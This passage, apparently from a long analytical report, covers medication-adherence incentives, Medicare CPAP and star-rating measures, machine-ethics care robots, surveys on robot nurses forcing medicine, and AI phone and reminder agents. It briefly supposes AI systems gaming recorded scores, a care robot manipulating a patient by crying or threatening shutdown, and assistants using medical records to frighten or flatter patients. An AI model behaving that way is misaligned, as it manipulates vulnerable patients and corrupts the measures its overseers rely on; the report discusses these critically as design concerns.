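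More than half of the patients and clinicians in the Dutch trial had ethical concerns, such as jealousy among patients, but the payments did not appear to damage relationships between patients and clinicians. *Ethical acceptability* concludes that payment is acceptable if the sum is moderate, refusing has no consequences, all patients are eligible and someone monitors their wellbeing. The English trial would have failed the third condition because it excluded people who already accepted most of their injections. Including them would be fairer, but much of the money would go to people who would have accepted their injections without it.

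Some staff resistance may soften. For *Financial incentives and long-acting injectable antipsychotics engagement*, researchers interviewed 14 mental health professionals and then showed them the evidence on payments. Their median support rose from 5 to 6.75 out of 10. Because the group was small and the change followed a presentation by researchers, this result is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

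### A breathing machine that patients must use to keep

The clearest example of coverage that depends on monitored use is continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), the usual treatment for sleep apnoea. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing during the night, and a bedside CPAP machine blows air through a mask to hold the throat open. Many people find the mask uncomfortable and stop using it.

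Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, covers the first three months of positive airway pressure treatment as a trial. CGS's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), guidance from a Medicare contractor, last reviewed in December 2025, sets out the conditions for continued coverage. The patient must see a clinician between days 31 and 91, and the clinician must document that the symptoms have improved and check machine data showing at least four hours' use a night on 21 of 30 consecutive nights (70%).

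The machine logs the hours, and many models send the log over a mobile network to a website that the equipment supplier can view. Noridian, another contractor, advises clinicians to stay in touch with the supplier or track the hours themselves, so that they can arrange the visit in time. The supplier needs records to support its claim to Medicare, so Medicare doesn't have to track each patient's use itself. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, puts the rate of improper payments for CPAP at 12.5% in *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Devices & Accessories*. That figure includes claims with missing paperwork, so it doesn't measure how many machines go unused.

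Patients who fall short lose coverage for the machine and have to pay for it themselves or return it. Medicare's policy has long allowed them to try again, but only after a new examination and another sleep study in a laboratory. Other payers have copied the usage test. The private insurer Excellus BlueCross BlueShield gives the same thresholds of four hours and 70% as an example of compliance in its policy *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure (CPAP) and Auto-Adjusting Positive Airway Pressure (APAP) Devices*, in force from October 2026. North Dakota HHS, the state's health department, approves three months' rental and considers another nine if the records show enough use.

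A patient can miss the threshold despite using the mask for more total hours than someone who meets it. Wearing it for 3 hours and 50 minutes every night adds up to 115 hours in a 30-day month and falls short, while wearing it for exactly four hours on 21 nights and not at all on the other nine adds up to 84 hours and qualifies.

It also cuts off some people who would have succeeded later. The Hospitalist's *CMS CPAP Rule Could Deny Coverage for Some Who Benefit Long Term* describes a study of 132,492 patients at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. Among those who would have failed Medicare's test, 36% were still using the machine a year later, at levels researchers associate with a benefit. According to the trade publication RT Magazine, symptoms improved in patients who used it for at least two hours a night. This doesn't prove that two hours is enough, because people who feel better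 have more reason to keep using the machine.

The same study offers some support for the rule, since nearly two-thirds of the people who would have failed were no longer using the machine to that extent. Medicare has a legitimate interest in not renting machines that go unused, but it could protect that interest by allowing a longer trial or by accepting fewer hours of use from someone whose symptoms have clearly improved.

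Whether the condition is an offer or a threat depends on how one defines the patient's entitlement. Medicare could argue that it promised only a three-month trial, so a patient who fails it loses nothing she was owed. But if people were owed only what the rules promised, an insurer could turn any threat into an offer by rewriting its policy. Wertheimer's baseline is what people are morally owed. If Medicare patients are owed treatment that works for them, taking the machine from the woman who benefits at 3 hours and 50 minutes leaves her worse off than she is entitled to be, while taking it from someone who never wears it does not.

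The rule makes no exception for patients who want the treatment without the monitoring. Someone who wears the mask every night but refuses to share the log will fail, because the clinician has no data to check. At a minimum, patients should know this before they take the machine home.

### Why insurers had little reason to require digital pills

Critics expected insurers to treat digital pills in a similar way. Salmanowitz suggested that insurers might pay patients to share their data with doctors, as some workplace wellness schemes reward people for sharing health information. In an interview for Drug Topics' *"Smart" Therapeutics Create Ethical Conundrums* (2022), the bioethicist Craig Klugman predicted that an insurer might text a patient about a forgotten pill and warn her that it would stop covering the drug unless she took it as prescribed.

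For MyCite, the prediction made little financial sense. An insurer that required the sensor would have paid about 85 times the price of generic aripiprazole to find out whether a patient was swallowing the drug, with no good evidence that the sensor would prevent expensive hospital stays. CPAP differs on both counts because the recorder is built into the machine, which is what the insurer is paying for.

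The prediction is more plausible for a very expensive drug with a cheap sensor. An insurer paying tens of thousands of dollars for a course of treatment might well want proof that the patient was taking it. Sensor errors could then end a patient's coverage. If a system detects 90% of the doses a patient swallows, someone who takes 85% of her doses will have a recorded rate of 76.5%. If the insurer required 80%, she would lose her coverage because the sensor missed doses she had taken.

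Salmanowitz's milder version, a reward for sharing data, is an offer if the reward comes on top of what members were already entitled to. If they were entitled to the old premium, it becomes a threat when the insurer raises everyone's premium by $50 and then gives the $50 back only to those who wear the patch.

### How Medicare turns refills into stars

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which replace the government's own coverage, and Part D plans, which cover prescription drugs. CMS rates these plans from one to five stars each year. It scores Advantage plans with drug coverage on up to 43 measures, and the 2027 ratings will affect bonus payments in 2028 (CMS, *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings*, 2026).

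*Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits by insurers that want CMS to recalculate their scores, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

Three of the measures concern adherence to diabetes drugs, statins and a common group of blood pressure drugs. Each is the percentage of eligible members whose PDC is at least 80% (PQS, 2024). The measures exclude some patients, including people in hospice care and, for the diabetes measure, anyone who takes insulin. If 860 of a plan's 1,000 eligible statin users reach 80%, the plan scores 86% on the statin measure. CMS converts each score into stars using cut-offs that it recalculates each year from the plans' performance, so a plan can improve its score and still lose a star if its competitors improve more.

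CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* gives each adherence measure a weight of 3. Together the measures account for 9 of the 81 points of weight (about 11%) for an Advantage plan scored on every measure, and 9 of 28 (about 32%) for a stand-alone drug plan. Hospital readmissions, which are much closer to what patients care about, also have a weight of 3. CMS classes the adherence measures as "intermediate outcomes", alongside blood pressure and blood sugar control. This is generous, because refill records, unlike blood pressure readings, don't measure anything about the patient's body.

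PQA confirms that CMS will soon adjust the adherence scores for members' sociodemographic characteristics, which should stop the agency from penalising plans for enrolling people who face more obstacles. CMS gives a substantially revised measure a weight of 1 in its first year, so RISE, an organisation for health insurance professionals, expects the weight of each adherence measure to fall to 1 in the 2028 ratings and return to 3 in 2029.

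Baltimore Health Analytics' *Star Ratings* lists another change for 2028, the end of a correction to PDC for hospital stays. Hospitals supply patients' medicine during a stay, so a patient who stays ten days may refill her own prescription ten days late. That could lower her PDC for the year by almost three points even if she misses no doses.

CMS (2026) announced in April that it is also removing 11 measures, most of them administrative, so adherence will count for more in 2029. PQS's *Half the Score* claims that the adherence, blood pressure and blood sugar measures will then make up 43% of the total. This looks too high, because RISE cites a breakdown in which all the pharmacy measures together account for 20%. PQS also has a commercial interest in persuading insurers that pharmacies drive their ratings.

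On 20 November 2026, CMS proposed a larger overhaul of the system. Over ten years, insurers would receive upwards of $100 billion less than they otherwise would, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*. *CMS proposes changes to MA, Part D, MDPNP, and Star Ratings* (2026), from NCPA, a trade body for independent pharmacies, explains that only 15 measures would remain. They would focus on clinical outcomes and patients' experience, with a few process measures where performance is low. NCPA does not list the 15, and the adherence measures could plausibly be kept or dropped.

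### Raising the score without improving health

The 80% threshold gives insurers a reason to concentrate on people just below it. Over a full year, a member with a PDC of 78% needs about one more week's supply to count as adherent. Raising another member from 20% to 70% would give her six more months of medicine but add nothing to the insurer's score.

Automatic refills are an easy way to raise patients above the adherence threshold. A pharmacy that mails a 90-day supply every quarter can give a patient a PDC close to 100% even if she stopped taking the tablets in January. Long supplies inflate the figure even without automatic refills, because a patient who stops after ten days has 30 covered days with a monthly supply and 90 with a quarterly one. From 2014, CMS expected Part D pharmacies to get a patient's consent before each automatic delivery, partly to prevent waste, though it later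 relaxed this for refills.

An insurer can also raise a plan's score by improving its records. If it persuades a member who pays cash for her statin to show her insurance card, the score rises even though she takes the same tablets as before.

Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a measure can stop measuring what people chose it for once they use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. The law applies equally to an insurer chasing a bonus and an AI agent pursuing a recorded score.

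Suppose that 70 of a plan's 100 statin users reach a PDC of 80%, and 63 of those 70 take their tablets. The refill record is then a fairly good guide to who is taking the drug. The plan signs up the other 30 for automatic delivery, and 20 of them reach the threshold, but only five of those 20 start taking the drug. The plan's score rises from 70% to 90%, while the proportion of passing patients who take the drug falls from 90% to 76%.

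The measure would still be somewhat informative, and insurers can raise their scores in ways that help patients. Automatic delivery is useful to someone who wants her medicine but keeps running out. Eliminating the charge for a statin would help people who had stopped taking it because of the price. But the bonus is the same whether or not patients take the extra tablets.

Comparing plans does not show whether higher adherence scores improve health, because plans with high scores may have more members who look after themselves (the healthy adherer effect). Trials that raised adherence are more informative. In the statin trials described earlier, lotteries and texts raised adherence without changing cholesterol. Those trials were small and measured bottle openings rather than refills, so they don't rule out a benefit across millions of people. CMS could use data it already collects to check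 whether blood pressure control improves in plans whose adherence scores for blood pressure drugs go up.

Patients may count as non-adherent for the year even if they stopped a drug for a good reason. If a doctor takes a woman off her statin because it makes her muscles ache, she keeps her coverage and nobody is threatening her, since the bonus goes to the insurer. But the insurer has a reason to call her and her doctor about a decision they have already made. A doctor who earns a share of the bonus has a conflict of interest when advising her and should tell her about it.

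The pressure could be harder to resist in psychiatry. NCQA, a US non-profit, runs a separate rating system for health plans. Its *2027 Health Plan Ratings Required HEDIS and CAHPS Measures* (2026) includes adherence to antipsychotics among people with schizophrenia, with a weight of only 1. The measure still gives insurers a reason to prefer long-acting injections, which secure several weeks of adherence at a time, even if the patient would rather have tablets.

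## Robots that must respond when a patient refuses medicine

The dispensers described earlier respond to a missed dose with a fixed sequence of alerts, such as a beep, then a text, then a call to a relative. A simple device follows the same sequence whether the dose is a vitamin or insulin. Around 2010, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a robot to take account of how much the dose mattered. They worked in machine ethics, the study of how to give machines principles for acting well, and the patient who refuses medicine became one of the field's standard problems.

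### How the reminder robot worked

The Andersons used Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. According to their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, it could find a patient, bring the medicine, hold a conversation and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer first entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, the greatest benefit expected from the drug, and how long it would take to lose that benefit.

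The robot used these to calculate how far each possible action would satisfy or violate its three duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding patients too often or reporting them too soon violates their autonomy. Because the scores changed over time, an action that was wrong at nine o'clock could be right by noon. The robot gave a reminder when that scored better than leaving the patient alone, and it emailed the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons assumed the patient was a competent adult.

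They also described a larger system, EthEl, which would work in a care home all day. It would fetch drinks, carry messages, look for a nurse when a resident was in distress and recharge itself when it had nothing more urgent to do. Reminding a resident about medicine would be one of its many tasks, and it would use the same kind of principle to decide which task came first.

### A rule learned from four cases

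The Andersons had developed their method in an earlier program, MedEthEx, which advised health workers and took no action itself. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained it to determine whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

The right response to a refusal depends partly on whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. The team counts a decision as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or an irrational fear. Three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of these cases, using answers that the team believed most ethicists would accept.

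| The refusal | Right answer |
|---|---|
| A man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept |
| A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, convinced that the cancer has gone | Try again |
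| A patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again |

For each case, the team scored both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores −2 for preventing harm, −2 for doing good and +2 for autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The program subtracted the worse action's scores from the better one's, giving differences of −4, −4 and +3. It then searched for minimum differences that would admit every right answer and exclude every wrong one.

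The system learned from the antibiotic case that accepting a refusal is right whenever accepting scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, however bad its other two scores are. This happens only when the refusal is fully autonomous. The other cases added further conditions, and the result is a rule that people can read. The health worker should try again only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Under this rule, the health worker accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and tries again in the other seven.

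The robot's rule was similar but had no condition about how autonomous the refusal was. The robot had to challenge any refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely damage the patient's welfare. The man with religious objections to the antibiotic would not be challenged under the 2006 rule, but the robot would report him to his doctor. Reporting him is milder than having a doctor argue with him at the bedside, which may excuse some of the difference. The robot could not have applied the missing condition anyway, because none of its five inputs concerned the patient's reasons.

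### A refused painkiller and a refused antibiotic

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot brings each medicine at 8 am and the patient refuses it. Harm and lost benefit both grow steadily on a scale from 0 to 2. The robot reminds the patient again when harm reaches 0.5 and emails the doctor when it reaches 1. Lost benefit counts only from 1.5 upwards because the rule excludes less severe losses.

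| | Painkiller | Antibiotic for a dangerous infection |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest harm from missing the dose | 0 | 2 |
| Time for that harm to develop | Not applicable | 12 hours |
| Greatest benefit | 1 | 2 |
| Time until the benefit is lost | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Second reminder | None | 11 am |
| Email to the doctor | None | 2 pm |

If a patient refuses the painkiller, the robot waits and takes no further action. She stays in some pain, which is her choice, and by noon the dose would no longer help. If she refuses the antibiotic, the robot waits three hours, reminds her, and waits another three before emailing the doctor, who can ask her why she refused.

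The robot never goes further, because the Andersons gave it no action that involved force. They had likewise left the score of −2 for autonomy unused in 2006, because forcing treatment was never an option in the program. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, describes a later version of the robot. An example table there scores warning the patient at −1 for autonomy and notifying someone at −2, which makes telling the doctor the most serious intrusion on the list.

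### Who sets the harm numbers

The doctor sets these numbers, and small changes to them can alter what the robot does. Suppose she decides that untreated pain will keep the patient in bed, and raises the painkiller's greatest harm from 0 to 1, developing over four hours. The robot now gives a second reminder at 10 am and emails the doctor at noon, although the patient has refused the same tablet for the same reason as before. A doctor who worries about being blamed could enter high numbers for every drug, and the robot would report almost every lasting refusal without any change to its ethical principle.

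The inputs also cover the harm from missing the drug but not the harm from taking it, so a patient who refuses because the tablets make him vomit cannot add that to the calculation. The doctor could account for the vomiting by entering a lower benefit, but only if she knew about it and agreed that it mattered.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons accept that a doctor's instructions should carry great weight. In their example, an elderly man asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If his doctor has told the robot to contact her when he drinks more than a certain amount, it should refuse the wine and contact her. This leaves the judgement to a clinician, which is better than leaving it to a programmer who has never met the patient. But the patient has no say in the limit and may not know it exists. It would be fairer for the doctor and patient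 to agree, before the robot arrives, on the limit and on when the robot will email the doctor. That would also fit the modern meaning of adherence, which depends on agreement.

The Andersons' general safeguard is to let machines decide only where ethicists agree. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* objects to building moral principles into software because neither philosophers nor the public agree on which are right. The Andersons can reply that people who disagree about theory often agree about cases, and they tested this. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) asked five ethicists 28 questions and compared their answers with those of GenEth, a program that learns principles for any kind of dilemma in much the same way as MedEthEx. The questions covered medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

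The five ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority never opposed it. One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, the rate was 95 of 112 (85%). About 60% of the questions were also cases the program had learned from, which made the test easier. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refused treatment, and Anderson and Anderson comment that a machine is less likely to be used for such a sensitive decision. Agreement about reminders was clearer. But a reminder robot faces the more disputed question as soon as the patient refuses, and by the Andersons' own standard that is a reason to pass the decision to a person.

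### When a resident says yes and leaves the pill

People often avoid a task without openly refusing it. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates a resident who puts off a reminder, then acknowledges it, but still does not take the pill. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reviews several times a week, or alert the care worker immediately.

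A built-in rule requires the robot to alert the care worker. The robot can break this rule if two conditions hold. First, a database of similar cases, judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience of elder care, must support the exception. Second, the exception must fit the robot's "character", a group of settings for the weight it gives to autonomy and wellbeing and the risk it tolerates. Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters with a painkiller, a blood pressure drug and insulin, each with either zero or two doses already missed.

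For insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident acknowledged the reminder without taking the dose. They did the same for the blood pressure drug after two missed doses. After two missed doses of the painkiller, their responses differed. The robot that put wellbeing first sent an immediate alert, while the one that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk reminded the resident once more and then made a record. The other two kept reminding her.

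Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for one of the two robots that kept asking about the painkiller. The other behaved identically and received two 3s. Identical behaviour could receive different ratings because the ethicists had been asked to take each robot's character into account. The ratings therefore partly measured whether a robot behaved in line with its settings, and are weak evidence that the settings themselves were acceptable.

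Ramanayake and Nallur expect care homes to choose each robot's character. A resident who skips her painkiller could then keep that private in one home but have it reported in another, even though her wishes were the same in both. The resident could choose the robot's character instead, at least for drugs where only her comfort is at stake. Her choice would work much like the advance agreements about ingestible sensors discussed earlier, and she could revise it.

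The simulation also assumes that a resident who leaves the pill meant to skip it. This protects people who prefer to say yes and be left alone, but it is risky for someone with a poor memory, who may have acknowledged the reminder sincerely and then forgotten it. As with a dispenser alert, it would be better to ask the resident first.

### Weighing duties and ruling actions out

A design from Tufts University begins by prohibiting some actions altogether. Wilson's *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks* describes a robot, SAM, whose patient, Patty, is distressed and does not want her medicine. If Patty has become attached to SAM, it could exploit this by crying, or by threatening to shut down unless she takes the tablets. On the scale of treatment pressures, crying is interpersonal leverage, while the warning of a shutdown is a threat, at least if Patty is entitled to the robot's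 help.

Wilson's planned software would block this emotional manipulation with a fixed constraint, no matter how effective the manipulation might be. SAM would then compare the remaining options, such as reasoning with Patty or listening to her worries, by estimating the value of each outcome and adjusting for empathy. Listening may not get Patty to take her tablets on time, but it could build trust that helps on other days. Wilson notes that giving Patty the medicine by force could be battery, which people often regard as impermissible when it is a means to an end, but he doesn't say that the software would rule it out.

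Both designs therefore put something off limits, since the Andersons left force off their robot's list of actions. The difference would appear if an engineer gave the robot stronger arms and added "restrain the patient" to the list. A system that only weighs duties could then select restraint once the harm score was high enough, while a written prohibition would prevent this until somebody removed it. Ramanayake and Nallur's scores illustrate the danger, because they rate restraint as only slightly worse for autonomy than an unwanted message. Alerting a care worker against the resident's wishes scores −0.7 and physically restraining her scores −1, though their robot has no option to restrain anyone.

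Fixed prohibitions also have drawbacks. Suppose a man with diabetes is confused by dangerously low blood sugar and pushes away a glucose drink. A nurse might reasonably hold the cup to his lips and persist. A robot that must never do so can only call for help, and he could come to harm before anyone arrives. Designers must also define what is prohibited. SAM may not cry to persuade a patient, but it may express concern, and if it tells a lonely person it is worried about her, it is already using her feelings to influence her to some extent.

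Prohibiting force seems justified despite its drawbacks. Cases like the glucose drink are rare, a robot may misjudge them, and patients can be sure that the machine in their bedroom will not hold them down. Weighing benefits and harms case by case is better suited to questions of timing, such as whether to give a second reminder at ten or eleven, where a mistake does little damage and no single rule would suit every drug.

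Designers can also limit what the robot does physically. Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, built a robot to help people sort pills into a weekly grid. It gave only as much help as the person needed and was not allowed to touch the pills or the person. The 31 people who tried it were students, so the study is weak evidence about older patients, but the design makes force impossible in ordinary use.

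### Nurses who are ordered to use force

Experiments can test whether the public would accept force from a robot. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews followed by four experiments, which all used versions of one story set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses medicine, and the chief physician tells a nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it. Lena knows that the drug is not absolutely indispensable. She either obeys and forces the patient to take it, or disobeys and respects the refusal. Lena is a 35-year-old woman in some versions and a robot in others.

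An anthropologist read the version in which a robot nurse uses force on the patient to 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes. The residents, whose average age was 80, most often reacted with aversion and fear, mainly because the patient no longer had control. This troubled many of them so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse because she would know what she was doing, but others pointed out that she could ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient.

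Two-thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for the robot's action, and many insisted that the robot was not. About half would have held a human nurse responsible. A patient whom a robot medicates by force may therefore feel that nobody in the room is responsible. Some of these residents would have wanted a person to come, so contacting someone may not always intrude on the patient, although the Andersons' robot treats an email to the doctor as a loss of autonomy.

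In the experiments, each participant read one version of the story and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

| Where | People analysed | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human nurse after using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
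| Online | 981 | Lena was competent or incompetent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | The patient lived or died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
| Online | 500 | The order came from a human or an AI doctor | About 0.7 |

Laakasuo and colleagues report a difference of 1.44 for the last experiment. Judging by the other statistics, this seems to be the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor, so the average gap was probably about half that. They also report 2,150 participants across the four experiments, but the samples they describe add up to 2,103 before exclusions.

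In every experiment, people judged the robot nurse more harshly than the human nurse for using force. They generally rated the two about the same when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. They also usually preferred a nurse who respected the refusal to one who used force, even though respecting it meant disobeying a doctor.

The robot's penalty remained when the story described the robot as precise and admired by its colleagues, so it did not arise simply because people assume that robots are incompetent. People rated every decision lower if the patient died the next day, even though the story did not link the death to the nurse's decision. The gap between robot and human remained in that case, and also when an AI replaced the human doctor. Participants were most approving when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor.

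The one exception was a human nurse whom the story described as incompetent. People rated her 0.35 points higher for obeying the order than for defying it. A further experiment with 403 people, reported in an appendix, found the same reversal for a nurse whose colleagues disliked her. People seem to want a nurse to overrule a doctor only if they trust her judgement. But they approved of the robot's disobedience more than its obedience even when it kept making mistakes. That preference would be a poor guide to design, because a robot that often makes mistakes is especially unsuited to overruling doctors.

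### A second test with a gentler robot

In 2023, a team in Lisbon published a similar experiment with 524 adults, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. The patient in their story lives at home, has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, again a human or a robot, explains either what the patient gains by taking it or loses by not taking it. Then Lena either accepts the refusal or, without using force, says that she does not accept it and that the patient will have to take the medicine.

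| Average score from 1 to 7 | Accepted the refusal | Did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

As in Finland, people preferred the nurse who respected the refusal. But unlike in Finland, they found it about as acceptable for the robot to insist as for the human. The sample was probably large enough to detect a gap like the Finnish one. Participants still held the human more responsible than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30).

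The obvious difference is that the Lisbon nurse only used words. People may accept a machine that argues with a patient but object to one that uses force. The studies also differed in country, wording and the patient's legal position, so this explanation remains a guess. A single experiment that varied only the method, from repeating a request to using force, would test it. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a similar 2020 study, in which people's ratings of care robots depended on both the kind of pressure and the seriousness of the patient's condition. No other team seems to have repeated the forced-medication experiments since the Lisbon study.

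People saw a nurse who insisted as colder but slightly more competent. They also saw her as slightly more trustworthy, but only when she had described the benefits of the medicine. A company that designed its robot to score well on trust might therefore make it more insistent, even though the same people considered insisting less morally acceptable.

### What opinions about stories can establish

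The researchers assigned the stories at random, so differences in the ratings must come from the stories or from chance. This makes the experiments good evidence that people in these samples judge some acts differently when a robot performs them. The experiments also help predict public reactions. A hospital that bought robots able to restrain patients should expect more anger than if nurses restrained them.

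They are a weaker guide to why people object. In the Finnish stories, the human nurse "decides" to use force, while the robot "calculates" that force is better. The colder verb may have lowered approval of the robot. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot also "calculates" when it respects the refusal, and people did not rate it lower for that. But the verb may sound worse when the robot concludes that someone should be overpowered than when it concludes that they should be left alone.

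The Finnish story also favours the patient. Readers know for certain that the nurse is right that the drug is not indispensable. A real hospital could not be certain, because the robot's database might be out of date or lack the test result that worried the doctor. Approval of the robot's disobedience in the story is therefore not evidence that people would want robots to overrule doctors in general, and it does not show what they would think if a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life.

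A robot allowed to disobey orders for a patient's good could also disobey the patient. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) discusses when machines should refuse orders, and gives the example of an assistant robot that will not bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The Finnish participants approved of a robot that refused to use force on someone, which limits the robot's power. Refusing the beer extends that power over the owner's choices, and the experiments did not test refusals like that.

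Few of the participants are likely to have been in the patient's position. The care home residents came closest, but they, like the library visitors, were imagining compulsory treatment. Someone whom nurses have held down might prefer a machine because it could not be angry with them, or might find it far more frightening. Researchers could ask such people directly, as the Oxford survey did about sensors on acute wards.

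Even a perfect survey could not settle whether forcing medicine on someone is right. Patients with schizophrenia would have the same claim to refuse even if most people approved of robots restraining them. In the Lisbon study, participants rated the nurse who would not accept the refusal 4.54 for moral acceptability, above the middle of the scale, although the patient was a competent adult with a clear legal right to refuse.

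## Language-model agents told to improve a patient's health

Unlike the Andersons' robot, a language model can ask a patient why she is refusing a medicine, and can usually make sense of the answer. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a phone line or a medical record, and letting it take a series of steps towards a goal. A goal like "improve this patient's health" is hard to measure, so a developer may well substitute something easier to count, such as recorded doses.

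### Phone calls that ask about medicines

South Korea already uses such agents. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* describes Talking Buddy, a system from the Korean company Naver Cloud that phones tens of thousands of older people. It asks whether they have taken their medicines, how they slept and how they feel, and it alerts a social worker if it detects something unusual. In 2024 it called a 77-year-old woman who was vomiting and in severe abdominal pain. She managed only a few words before hanging up, but the system alerted a social worker, who arranged help, and surgeons operated on her hernia. The case shows that a call can save someone, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how many alerts are false.

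*Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Naver's CLOVA CareCall works. Staff at a public institution register a person on a website, and the software phones that person at regular intervals. A call lasts about 90 seconds and covers meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out. The software classifies each answer as "Yes" or "No" and sends staff a report. If nobody picks up, it retries up to three times and then reports the missed call. By March 2025, about 30,000 people were using the service through 140 institutions.

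Sorting patients' answers into yes or no would work badly for medicines. "I took the white one, but not the one that makes me dizzy" fits neither category, and the useful part is the patient's reason for skipping the second medicine.

Kang and colleagues, some of whom work for Naver Cloud, followed 80 people with dementia who received two calls a week for 31 weeks. The participants' median depression score fell from 8.5 to 6.0 out of 15, and their median memory score rose from 3 to 4 out of 10. Attention and language did not change. The study had no control group, so the improvement could have other causes, including practice at the memory test. The team did not measure adherence. The review *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* covers eight studies with 611 participants. These also focused on depression and loneliness, and none lasted longer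 than 12 weeks.

Another study suggests that a completed call is weak evidence of how someone is doing. *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an analysis of calls from two Seoul services in 2024, one using a language model and the other a fixed script. The researchers divided people by how much they talked. The talkative group used words for pain, anxiety and resignation about three times as often, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of answers, but both groups expressed thanks at nearly the same rate. A polite "yes, thank you" is therefore poor evidence that someone is well or has taken their tablets.

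Yesil also blames rigid scripts for hiding distress. People who spoke to the language model were more likely to be in the talkative group, but the researchers did not assign people to the services at random, so the two services may have had different kinds of users.

### Reminders that an algorithm learns to choose

Other systems use reinforcement learning to learn which reminder works for which patient. The program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually chooses the actions with higher rewards more often. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which tested this approach in 60 people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar was above target.

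All the patients kept their diabetes tablets in electronic bottles that recorded doses. In the intervention group, the software received a daily reward equal to the share of the previous day's doses that the bottles had recorded, then chose the next text message. A text could stress the benefits of taking the medicine or the dangers of missing it, mention loved ones, report how many days the patient had taken their medicine that week, or ask a question to prompt reflection. The control group received no such messages.

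Over six months, recorded adherence averaged 74.3% with the messages and 67.7% without. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Adherence varied so much between patients that chance could easily explain the raw gap of 6.6 points, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The trial had no group that received ordinary texts, so it cannot show whether the learning added anything. Lauffenburger and colleagues do not report whether patients' blood sugar fell.

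The software initially favoured messages about the dangers of missing doses, and later moved towards positive ones. This shift is encouraging, but the software was only following the reward, and would have sent more frightening messages if those had led to more recorded doses. The main protection for patients was that the software could only pick from 128 texts written by the researchers and could not alter the record, because the bottles logged the openings.

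Researchers are trying similar methods on other habits. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a trial of phone notifications about salt for people with high blood pressure. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) sets out plans for ADAPT, a trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks and personalise exercise support for half of them.

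### Assistants that read medical records

Some newer assistants can read a patient's medical record. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their records and ask questions about them. An assistant with access to a prescription, a kidney test and a missed refill might work out that a patient had a good reason to stop a drug. The same records would also give it more information about what might frighten or flatter her into starting again.

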